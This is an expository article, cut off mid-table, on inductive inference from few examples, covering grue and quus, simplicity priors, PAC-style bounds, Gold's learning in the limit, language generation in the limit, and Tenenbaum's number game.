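# Inductive inference from few examples: fitting observed pairs and identifying the rule

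## Fitting the examples and finding the rule

Inductive inference is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule that also covers cases not yet seen. A child who has learned "walked" and "jumped" and then says "runned" has made such an inference. Philosophers have long asked what could justify these inferences, psychologists study how people make them, and machine learning is largely about building programs that make them. A difficulty in all three fields is that a learner can reproduce every case it has seen without having found the rule behind them. It may have stored the cases, or found a different rule that happens to agree with them so far.

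A lookup table with three entries reproduces the pairs 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6 exactly. So do the rules 2x and 2x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3). The last rule looks contrived, but it fits because the extra term is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3.

| Candidate | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2 | 4 | 6 | no entry |
| 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

Each of the three pairs is an *example*, an observed input with its output. A *rule* is a procedure that gives an output for every input in some domain, including inputs the learner has not seen. If the domain here is the whole numbers, the lookup table is not a rule, because it has no entries past 3. If the person who wrote the pairs was doubling, then 2x is the *intended rule* and the cubic formula is a *rival rule*, one that differs from the intended rule but agrees with it on all the examples. The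 number 4 is a *discriminating input* because the two rules give different outputs for it.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of rules that a learner can consider. If a learner can consider only straight lines, any two of the pairs are enough to lead it to 2x, and it will never consider the cubic. If it can consider every polynomial, both 2x and the cubic are available, and it needs some basis other than the examples for choosing between them. That basis is the learner's *inductive bias*, which might be a preference for short formulas or a habit left over from earlier problems. Every learner needs such a bias. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm rests on restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

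More examples do not remove the difficulty. The rule 2x + c(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) fits the three pairs for any number c. Its output at 4 is 8 + 6c, which can be made to equal any number by choosing c. For example, it is 2 if c is −1 and 20 if c is 2. A fourth example, 4→8, eliminates all of these rules except 2x itself, but 2x + c(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) fits all four pairs, and its output at 5 is 10 + 24c. The same method works for any finite list of examples, since one can always add a term that is zero at every input on the list and nowhere else. Infinitely many rules therefore fit any finite set of pairs. If the possible inputs and outputs are limited to finite sets, the number of fitting rules is finite but can still be large. With whole-number inputs from 1 to 10 and whole-number outputs from 0 to 20, about 1.8 billion rules (21 to the seventh power) fit the three pairs.

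### Grue and quus

Two philosophers built well-known arguments on this fact. Nelson Goodman's, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), concerns prediction and uses an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as grue if it is green and has been observed before a certain time t, or if it is blue and has not been observed before t. If t is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same record of success. But the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds dug up after t will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue. Neither hypothesis requires any emerald to change colour.

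Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make the word defective, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" applies to things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t", which also mentions a date. Although the argument does not make it reasonable to expect blue emeralds, it defeats any account of induction on which the form of the inference is enough ("every A so far has been B, so the next A will be B"), because that form licenses predicting blue emeralds after t as well as green ones.

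Saul Kripke's argument, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns what a person means. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5. According to the sceptic, this person has always used "+" for a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* reproduces from the book:

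x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

All of the person's past answers are correct on either reading. The sceptic agrees that the suggestion is wild and surely false, and asks only which fact about the person makes it false. Sider's teaching handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes the line the puzzle depends on: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

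The sceptic can challenge the obvious answers. If the person learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the combined heap, the sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting or some deviant procedure that agrees with it for small heaps. An appeal to how the person *would* answer if asked faces a similar problem. Those dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, and another function could match addition up to that limit and give 5 beyond it. Definitions of "quus" also differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the condition on the sum instead of on the two numbers, so 40 quus 30 is 5, whereas Kripke's own definition makes it 70.

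The two arguments are easy to confuse, but Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"*, quotes Kripke's own way of separating them. Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass, which has been grue until now, will go on being grue. Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, asks who can say that by "green" I did not mean grue all along. In a test of generalisation, the learner faces Goodman's problem, since there are too many ways to go on from a few cases. The tester has only a finite list of the learner's answers, which fits too many rules, and so faces something like the sceptic's problem. The tester need not accept Kripke's sceptical conclusion that no fact settles what anyone means, only that the answers alone do not settle which rule the learner is following.

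### Why the simplest rule depends on the language

Most people instinctively choose the simplest rule that fits, but which rule looks simplest depends on the notation. The rule 2x is shorter than its rival only in a notation that has a sign for multiplication and none for the cubic. Suppose a language has a basic operation D, where D(x) is what we would write as 2x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3). In that language the rival rule is D(x), and doubling is D(x) − (x−1)(x−2)(x−3). Hutter (2009) similarly notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that Occam's razor seems to favour the green hypothesis, but that the grue hypothesis becomes the simpler one once "grue" and "bleen" are available as predicates.

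This trick can make any theory simple. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, wanted to define laws of nature as the regularities in the theory that best balances simplicity and information, but he saw that a perverse vocabulary would undermine this definition. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to things in exactly those possible worlds where the theory is true. The whole theory can then be stated as a single axiom, "everything is F". Simplicity therefore can't be used to choose between theories unless something restricts the vocabulary.

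Goodman's own restriction was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many predictions about new cases and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, Goodman would keep the one with the better entrenched predicate. This describes well what sensible people do, but it is less clear why one community's verbal habits should be a guide to emeralds. Entrenchment also depends on history, so a learner whose history differs from the test designer's may have different words entrenched.

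Lewis looked for the restriction in the world instead. He held that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and that we should compare theories only when their basic vocabulary refers to perfectly natural properties. That rules out F. It also bears on meaning, because Lewis thought words are more eligible to refer to natural properties than to unnatural ones. Someone *can* refer to grueness, but an interpretation of their words that brings it in is to that extent worse. Lewis said that explaining what makes a formulation simple was still an "unsolved and difficult problem", though no longer a hopeless one. If he is right that doubling and greenness are more natural than their rivals, a learner has a reason to prefer them, but this isn't evidence that any particular learner does.

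The most precise reply measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. Imagine a universal computer, which can run any program whatever, and feed it a string of coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of l bits is 2^−l, so a 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand tries and a 20-bit program about once in a million. The prior weight of some data x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* writes it as

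M(x) = Σ 2^−l(p), where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Every program that reproduces the data remains a candidate, and the short ones receive most of the weight. In any ordinary programming language, the program for 2x is shorter than the program for the cubic, so 8 receives more weight than 14.

But there are many universal computers, and one of them has D built in. The standard defence is an invariance theorem. Adding a translator of fixed length turns a program in one universal language into a program in another, so the choice of language changes program lengths by at most a constant. As *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) explains, a finite amount of data will eventually override the difference. Sterkenburg proves a bound on how large the effect can be. Let a predictor's loss at each step be minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.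 The total loss of a weighted mixture of predictors then exceeds that of any member by at most −log w, where w is that member's starting weight. With logarithms to base 2, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than a member with a starting weight of 2^−10, however long the sequence.

This guarantee is good when there is plenty of data, but much weaker when there are only three examples. Two rules that both reproduce the examples without error give them the same probability, so Bayes's rule leaves the odds between the rules where the choice of language set them. Only data on which the rules disagree can change those odds, and in the doubling case the rules first disagree at x = 4.

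Solomonoff's predictor is also impossible to build, because no program can compute M exactly. More generally, no computable predictor can eventually get every computable sequence of 0s and 1s right. Sterkenburg gives a short form of the argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam. If such a predictor existed, we could construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which it gave a probability of no more than one half. This sequence would be computable because the predictor is, but the predictor would never settle on it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the worries about language and computability make each other worse. Defenders answer the first by appealing to convergence in the long run, and the second by appealing to approximations that a real machine could run. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behavior as the original, so they cannot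 give both answers together. Hutter thinks that Solomonoff's theory overcomes the grue problem, but concedes that the arguments will probably not yet persuade the scientific world. The dispute matters little for a test with a handful of examples, since even the defenders' guarantee takes effect only as data accumulate.

### Two meanings of "identifying the rule"

Suppose a learner answers 8 and then doubles every number it is given. It has identified the rule in the sense that it gives the right output for every input in the domain, which we can call *identification by output*. A stricter sense, *identification by procedure*, also requires the learner to reach those outputs by the concepts or steps the designer had in mind.

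Sorting a list of numbers shows how much fitting the examples can differ from finding the rule. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two front numbers. Both methods return the same result for every list, so comparing final lists can't distinguish them. A tester who can watch the steps will see a large difference. On a list of 1,000 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000.

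Identification by output is often enough. For example, any algorithm that sorts a payroll correctly will do. But identification by output is always relative to a domain. Someone who computes quus has identified addition by output only if the numbers being added never exceed 56. The procedure matters when a tester can check only part of the domain, which is nearly always the case, because the procedure determines the outputs on the rest. It also matters when the tester wants to know about the procedure itself, for instance whether an AI model uses the concepts that people use.

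### Testing a learner

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between *performance* and *competence*. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes performance as observed behaviour, such as a test score, and competence as the underlying general ability that the test is meant to measure. People can perform below or above their competence. A person who understands addition may forget to carry a digit, and a person who has memorised the answer sheet may get everything right. Wrong answers can also have more than one explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. These answers fit both addition with a regular slip and the correct use of some other rule.

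The usual safeguard in machine learning is the *held-out test*, in which the developer trains the model on most of a large set of examples and tests it on the rest. This catches a learner that has only stored its training examples, since a lookup table has no entry for a new input. It is much less effective at detecting a rival rule, because the held-out inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. If that source contains only sums of numbers below 57, a model that has learned quus will answer every test question correctly.

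A model can learn from examples in two ways. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, its *weights*, which determine the output it produces for a given input. During training, a program runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This is learning in weights, and it usually takes a large number of examples. A large language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. If someone types the three doubling pairs followed by "4→", the model will continue the pattern. This is *in-context learning*. It works with a handful of examples because earlier training has already given the model a strong inductive bias. The weights don't change, so the learning doesn't last beyond the conversation. Some systems combine the two methods. The top-scoring program in a 2024 competition on ARC puzzles used test-time training,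 in which a program continues to adjust its weights during the test.

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a set of puzzles to measure inference from few examples. Each task gives a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids showing the same transformation before and after. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new test grid. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with ten possible colours. Beger and colleagues follow the rule that an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet built the puzzles around ideas that people seem to have from early on, such as objects, number and simple geometry. He also counts on the solver to have a particular inductive bias, which is to prefer a simple combination of those ideas to a complicated one if the simple one fits the demonstrations. A model usually receives the grids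 as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9.

That last detail can change which rule is simplest. Beger and colleagues gave several 2025 models tasks from ConceptARC, an easier relative of ARC, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the output grid. For comparison, they used answers that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues had collected from people for a 2023 study. In one task the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. This rule fits all the demonstrations but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. The designers had meant the colour numbers as arbitrary labels, but for a solver that reads digits, "the lower number" is as short and obvious a description as "the top one" is for a person looking at a picture. In another task the intended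 rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead collected the least frequent values, put them in ascending order and took the second smallest. Both rules happened to give the same output on that test grid, so the model's answer was correct.

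## How many examples it takes to settle on a rule

The most direct way to learn from examples is elimination. A learner starts with every rule in its hypothesis space and crosses out each one that gets an example wrong. The number of examples this takes depends mostly on which rules the learner started with.

Suppose some blocks differ in size (large or small), colour (red or blue) and shape (round or square). That makes 8 kinds of block. A rule labels each kind "yes" or "no", so there are 2^8 = 256 possible labellings. Each new kind the learner sees labelled halves the number of labellings that remain, so 16 are left after four. Those 16 include every possible way of labelling the four unseen kinds, so for any one of those kinds, 8 labellings give "yes" and 8 give "no". The learner has eliminated 240 of the 256 labellings and still has no reason to expect one answer over the other. Even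 after seven labels, the two remaining labellings disagree about the eighth kind.

Suppose the learner considers only the six rules that name a single feature, such as "large" or "blue". Two labeled blocks aren't always enough to identify the rule, because two yes-or-no labels have only four possible combinations. Three are enough if the blocks are chosen so that each rule gives them a different combination of labels.

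| Rule | Large red round | Large blue square | Small red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | yes | yes | no |
| Small | no | no | yes |
| Red | yes | no | yes |
| Blue | no | yes | no |
| Round | yes | no | no |
| Square | no | yes | yes |

The choice of blocks matters. If every large block the learner sees is red and every small one is blue, it can see four different blocks and still be unable to tell whether the rule is "large" or "red".

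The even split among the 256 labellings is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. If all possible labellings have equal weight, every learner does equally well on average on inputs it has not seen, whether it follows the pattern in its examples or predicts the opposite. The result depends on the equal weights because, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains, they mean that the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others. The paper argues that real problems, by contrast, share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure well.

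So the theorems do not show that all learners are equally good in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that many standard algorithms get the necessary bias from a model the user supplies for each problem, rather than having it built in. In our example, the model would be the list of six rules. The user has to defend that choice of model, and can do so with knowledge of the problem. Testing a rule on held-out data also requires a bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that scientists' preference for such tests must correspond to an assumption that some targets are more likely than others.

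### A bound for random examples

For a finite hypothesis space, a short calculation gives a number of examples that is always enough. Suppose that examples arrive at random and independently from some source. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong output for more than a fraction ε of the inputs from that source. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the space H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all m examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that

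m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

This is known as the *Occam bound*, because a smaller hypothesis space needs fewer examples. For a space of 2^20 rules, about a million, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 10 × (13.86 + 3.00) = 168.6, so 169 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules adds only about seven more, but halving ε doubles the total.

After 169 examples, there is at least a 95% probability that every rule in the space that fits them all is wrong on at most 10% of inputs from the same source. The learner may still have the wrong rule. Suppose one in a hundred addition problems from a source contains a number of 57 or more. The quus rule from the previous section is wrong only on those problems, so it has about an 18% chance (0.99^169) of fitting all 169 examples. Such a fit is consistent with the guarantee, because the rule's 1% error rate is below the 10% limit.

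The bound can also be much higher than necessary. For the six block rules, it is 48 random examples at the same settings, but seven are enough because any two of those rules disagree on at least half of the blocks. We have also seen that three well-chosen examples give certainty. With all 256 labellings in the space, the bound is 86 examples, but there are only 8 kinds of block, and the learner will almost certainly have seen every kind by then.

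With three examples, the bound gives no useful guarantee, because even a single rule that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has a 73% chance of fitting three random examples. The calculation also requires the learner to fix its hypothesis space before seeing the examples, so someone who looks at three pairs and then invents a rule to fit them can't count that as the only rule considered.

One can also limit the number of mistakes instead of the number of examples. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, describe the *halving algorithm*, in which the learner gives whatever answer most of the rules that fit every example so far give. When that answer is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong too, and the learner eliminates them. With 2^20 yes-or-no rules, one of them correct, this learner makes at most 20 mistakes, however the inputs are chosen. However, the next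 mistake may come only after a long run of correct answers. Even after a thousand in a row, thousands of rules may remain that have given the same answer on every input so far.

### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold, who was interested in how children learn to speak, dropped the limit on the number of examples. In his model, a language is a set of strings. The learner receives the strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every string in the language eventually appears. After each one, it guesses a language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is always the same and correct, though it need not know that it has reached that point.

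A learner can identify every finite set of numbers in this way by always guessing exactly the set it has seen so far. But Gold proved that if we add even one infinite set to the finite ones, no learner can identify them all. For example, suppose the sets are all the finite sets of whole numbers and the set of all whole numbers. An adversary can show the learner 1 repeatedly until it guesses {1}, which it must eventually do because that might be the whole set. The adversary then includes 2, repeating 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then includes 3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so this is a legitimate presentation of the infinite set, but the learner keeps returning to finite guesses and never settles.

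Many familiar families of languages contain every finite language and some infinite ones. One is the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The obstacle to learning such a family is the lack of negative examples, because if the learner guesses a set that is too large, nothing it sees afterwards will contradict the guess.

Dana Angluin found the condition that makes learning possible despite this. Each language L must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members such that no smaller language in the family that lies inside L contains them all. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess L without risking that the true language is a smaller one inside L. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in Gold's family, because any finite selection of its members is itself a language in the family. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles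 (2007) explain in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that a learner can identify a family in the limit only if its languages have tell-tales, and that this is also sufficient if a program can list the members of each tell-tale. The program need not indicate when a list is complete. The learner guesses the first language that contains every example seen so far and whose tell-tale members listed so far have all appeared.

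The survey shows that a learner cannot always avoid guessing too large a set. Some families can be identified in the limit, but not by a learner that changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. Such a learner could never recover from too large a guess, so it would have to avoid making one.

Tell-tales are useful for designing a test with only positive examples. If the intended rule is "even numbers" and the examples are 2, 4, 8 and 16, they also fit "powers of two", which is a smaller set, and adding more powers of two will not help. The designer needs to include a number such as 6. Whether a set of examples is a tell-tale depends on which other rules the learner considers, so the designer needs some idea of what those rules are.

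Gold's theorem has long been used in arguments about language acquisition. As Johnson (2004) describes the reasoning, if children get no negative evidence, something else must stop them from settling on too large a language, and some conclude that this must be an innate ability specific to language. Johnson notes that views differ on exactly what the theorem shows. A philosopher might reply that it does not seem to show that much, because it concerns learners who must succeed on every order of presentation, including orders chosen to mislead them. It does establish that a learner with only positive examples needs some restriction, either on the languages it considers or on how the examples arrive. The restriction could come from general habits of thought or from a faculty for language.

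### One correct program, correct behaviour, correct prediction

Pairs of inputs and outputs carry more information than positive examples do, because a pair such as 2→4 also rules out 5 as the output for 2. A learner with a list of rules can therefore use the first one that fits and move on when a pair contradicts it, a method called *identification by enumeration*. Every wrong rule ahead of the correct one differs from it at some input, so each wrong rule will eventually fail.

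Given a list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients, this learner will settle on 2x if the intended rule is doubling. But it can never signal that it has finished, because another polynomial always fits the pairs seen so far. Zeugmann and Zilles give Lindner's theorem, which generalizes this result. If a class contains a function that other members match over any initial stretch, however long, then no learner can both identify every member and signal when it has done so.

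Researchers have also used different standards of success. Gold's standard requires the learner to settle on one program that computes the function. For *behaviourally correct* learning, every program that it names after some point must compute the function, but it may go on switching between correct programs for ever. For *next-value* prediction, it names no program and only has to predict each new output correctly after some point. As Zeugmann and Zilles report, the classes of functions that are learnable by each standard form a strict order:

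next-value prediction ⊂ one correct program ⊂ correct behaviour

Prediction is the most restrictive, even though anyone with a correct program can use it to predict, because the definition requires the predictor to give some answer after any finite sequence of values, including sequences that come from no function in the class. Consider the functions whose first value, f(0), is the number of a program that computes f. A learner can identify any of them from one example by reading off f(0). The natural way to predict the next value is to run that program, but it may never stop if the first value is an arbitrary number, and no predictor that always answers can handle the whole class.

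A learner can learn more if it doesn't have to settle on one program. Suppose it can only reach a program with a finite number of errors, and doesn't know where they are. After each example, it can issue a new version that is corrected at every input seen so far. Once the examples have covered every error, all later versions are correct, though each may have different text. If the learner may use only a finite number of different programs, it can learn only the classes that are learnable under Gold's standard.

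None of the three standards guarantees identification by procedure, in the sense of the previous section. Even a learner that settles on one program may settle on insertion sort when the designer had merge sort in mind. No learner can succeed on all computable functions, even by the most permissive of the three standards. Two classes of functions that are learnable separately may not be learnable together. One learner can identify all the functions that are zero from some point on, and another can identify those whose first value encodes a program that computes them, but no single learner can identify both kinds. Widening the hypothesis space therefore does not always help, even with unlimited examples.

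### Producing new cases without knowing the rule

A learner with only positive examples can do more than Gold's results might suggest if it has to produce new strings from the language instead of naming the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is in the language and has not yet appeared among the examples. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of languages, meaning any list that we can number L1, L2, L3 and so on, even if it never ends.

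The theorem requires the target to be on the list. Every language on the list must also be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. Every string in the target must eventually appear as an example, though an adversary can choose the order. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list, but it can't ask whether a string belongs to the target, because it doesn't know which language is the target. Nobody tells it whether its own strings are correct.

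Arithmetic progressions show how generation can be easier than identification. Suppose the list contains every progression with a starting point, such as 5, 12, 19 and so on, and every progression that continues forever in both directions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that no learner can identify all of these in the limit. But a learner that has seen 5 and 12 can safely produce 19, 26 and 33 without knowing where the progression starts, or whether it has a start, because every progression on the list that contains 5 and 12 also contains those numbers.

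On other lists, the languages that fit the examples may have no further strings in common, so the learner has to risk generating an invalid string. Generating from the first language on the list that fits can fail, because if a language that strictly contains the target comes earlier, no example will ever contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language *critical* if it fits the examples so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits them. Any earlier language that lacks some string in the target will be ruled out when that string appears, so the target eventually becomes critical and remains so. Of any two critical languages, the later is contained in the earlier. In their solution, the learner looks at the first t languages at step t and generates from the last critical one. Eventually that language is always either the target or a subset of it, so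 every string it produces is valid. The algorithm can't directly check whether one infinite set contains another, so it compares larger and larger finite portions of the languages.

For a finite list of candidates, there is a number of examples, known in advance, after which the learner can always generate correctly, but there is no such number for identifying the target. Suppose the only two candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the target could be either set, but the learner can keep producing new even-length strings without making a mistake.

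For infinite lists of languages, the number of examples needed can depend on both the target and the order in which the examples arrive. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports a proof by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju that no algorithm can in general guarantee a number that depends only on the target if it can only check whether strings belong to languages on the list.

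With this method, the learner may keep moving to smaller and smaller subsets of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors to hallucination in language models, and its later narrowness to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They ask whether a learner must give up breadth to be sure of validity, and most of the later work addresses that question.

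One way to measure breadth is to order the target's strings and track what share of the first n the learner ever produces as n grows. The lowest level to which this share keeps returning is the *lower density*. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that the original algorithm has a lower density of zero on some lists. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei with the first improvement, a 2025 algorithm that always reaches at least 1/8. Later work raised this to 1/2 for every countable list, which is the best possible because an adversary can keep showing the earliest string that neither side has used, and so take half of the strings before the learner can.

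So a learner can generate validly and still achieve considerable breadth, at least on average. An average can hide long gaps if they are rare enough, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) is part of a newer effort to measure breadth locally. Allowing some errors does not always increase breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages for which a learner can generate validly but only with a density of zero, and allowing it to hallucinate at any rate does not raise that density. This collection is presumably uncountable, since every countable one allows a density of 1/2. The paper also shows that for any density up to 1/2 and any hallucination rate above zero, some collection has exactly those limits.

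The original theorem suggests that asking a learner for new instances of a concept may not show whether it has found the intended rule. The learner could produce valid instances indefinitely while using a much narrower rule. Asking it to judge instances chosen by someone else would be more likely to reveal that its rule is too narrow.

### The number game

In all of these models, an example either contradicts a rule or doesn't affect it. People seem to learn more than this from examples. Tenenbaum studied this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* with a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, is told they were chosen at random, and judges which other numbers the program would accept.

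Eight people each rated the probability that the program would accept each of 30 test numbers. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resembled 16, so they rated 8 higher than 9 or 6, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or close to 1, according to whether it was a power of two. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same with multiples of ten. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, the ratings fell gradually with distance and dropped below one half about two or three places outside the range of the examples.

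Elimination can't explain the sudden confidence in powers of two, because 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also even numbers. Tenenbaum's explanation is that they would be a strange sample of the even numbers. If the program accepts |h| numbers and each example is a random draw from them, the probability of n particular examples is

p(examples | h) = 1/|h|^n

if the rule h accepts all of them, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum calls the resulting preference for smaller sets the *size principle*. There are 6 powers of two up to 100, counting from 2, and 50 even numbers. After 16 alone, the examples favour "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After all four, they favour it by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1.

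The model combines these likelihoods with a prior probability for each rule. To predict whether the program will accept a new number, it adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include that number. After one example, many rules still have some probability, so the model's predictions look like judgements of similarity. After four powers of two, one rule has nearly all the probability, and the predictions look like the application of that rule. Tenenbaum concludes that the same process can produce both patterns, although the brain might still use different mechanisms to approximate it.

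A comparison with two simpler models tested which parts of the full model were necessary. One kept the averaging over rules but dropped the size principle. It did well after a single example, but its predictions did not become sharper with more examples. The other kept the size principle but always used the smallest rule that fitted, which worked for the powers of two but generalized too narrowly elsewhere. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle and 47% without the averaging.

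The number of examples a learner needs depends on how much smaller the best rule is than its nearest competitor. Three random examples are enough to favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by more than 100 to 1. The intervals 16–23 and 15–24 are closer in size, with 8 and 10 numbers, so after 16, 23, 19 and 20 the smaller one is ahead by only about 2.4 to 1. Reaching 100 to 1 would take 21 examples. Tenenbaum found the same contrast in other tasks. People learning a new word from photographs needed only three dalmatians to restrict the word to dalmatians. When the concepts were rectangles in a continuous space, which overlap heavily, the model needed about 50 examples to converge.

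The size principle does not solve the problem of rival rules. The smallest set that contains 16, 8, 2 and 64 is the set of just those four numbers, and the size principle gives it a higher likelihood than "powers of two" by a factor of (6/4)^4, or about 5. This set is the lookup table again, and it loses only because of the prior. Tenenbaum's hypothesis space contains 5,083 sets, of which 5,050 are intervals. The other 33 are sets that people find natural, such as squares, primes and multiples of small numbers, and "powers of two except 4 and 32" is not among them. Given such a bias, the model explains well how people move from vague to confident judgements, but it does not explain where the bias comes from. Its close fit is also weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because there were only eight participants and the experimenter built the hypothesis space by hand.

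### Sampled examples and taught examples

The factor 1/|h| is appropriate only if the examples are random draws from the set that the rule accepts. If someone instead draws numbers at random from 1 to 100 and reports whether the program accepts each one, the chance of drawing 16 is 1 in 100 whatever the rule is. If the first four numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program accepts them all, that result fits "even numbers" exactly as well as "powers of two". The examples eliminate some rules and leave the odds between the others unchanged, as in the model without the size principle.

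The same is true of most tasks with input-output pairs. In the doubling example, the tester chose the inputs and the rule determined only the outputs. There is therefore no smaller set to favour, and the preference for 2x still has to come from the prior.

Examples may also come from a teacher, who picks them with the learner in mind. Someone teaching "even numbers" would avoid showing only powers of two, because that would mislead the learner. A learner who knows this can draw a stronger conclusion from 16 than random sampling would justify. Suppose that the only two rules are "powers of two" and "even numbers", equally likely at first, and that the teacher shows one number. The teacher picks each number with a probability proportional to how strongly a learner who assumed random sampling would then believe the correct rule. A teacher of "even numbers" would show 16 only about once in 417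 times, compared with once in 50 under random sampling. A teacher of "powers of two" would still show it once in 6. After seeing 16, the learner's odds for "powers of two" are therefore about 69 to 1, compared with about 8 to 1 under random sampling. Two random examples that were both powers of two would give the same odds as the one taught example.

This works only if the teacher is choosing helpfully and the learner knows it. If a careless designer chose the examples, both kinds of learner will read too much into coincidental features. Suppose every demonstration in an ARC task happens to use a square grid. A learner who assumes a helpful teacher may decide that the squareness matters, because a good teacher would otherwise have varied it, while a learner who assumes nothing about how the examples were chosen has no reason to think so. The two can disagree on a rectangular test grid even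 with the same hypothesis space and prior. A designer who wants to interpret such a disagreement has to decide how to choose the examples and tell the learner how they were chosen.

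## How psychologists tell a learned rule from remembered examples

Much of the experimental work on concept learning goes back to *A Study of Thinking* (1956) by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin. They used 81 cards that differed in the number of borders and in the shape, colour and number of the figures. People learned which cards belonged to a concept and had to work out the rule that defined it, such as "red circles". Bruner and his colleagues were mainly interested in people's strategies, which, according to *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, have to balance information against mental strain and risk. But people can also learn to label a set of cards correctly by remembering each card, especially if the set is small.

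Many later experiments therefore have two stages. In the first, people see examples one at a time, answer each one, and learn whether they were right, until they answer correctly. In the second, they get no feedback, and the test includes new cases for which applying the rule and relying on remembered examples lead to different answers.

Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, borrowed a clear example of this design from Little and McDaniel. People learn to sort 12 invented words, such as "lonsink", into animals and plants. They aren't told that all the animal words end in k and all the plant words end in t. The test then mixes old words with three kinds of new ones.

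| Test word | Answer from the last letter | Answer from resemblance to old words |
|---|---|---|
| lonsink (old) | animal | animal |
| an unfamiliar stem ending in k | animal | no clear answer |
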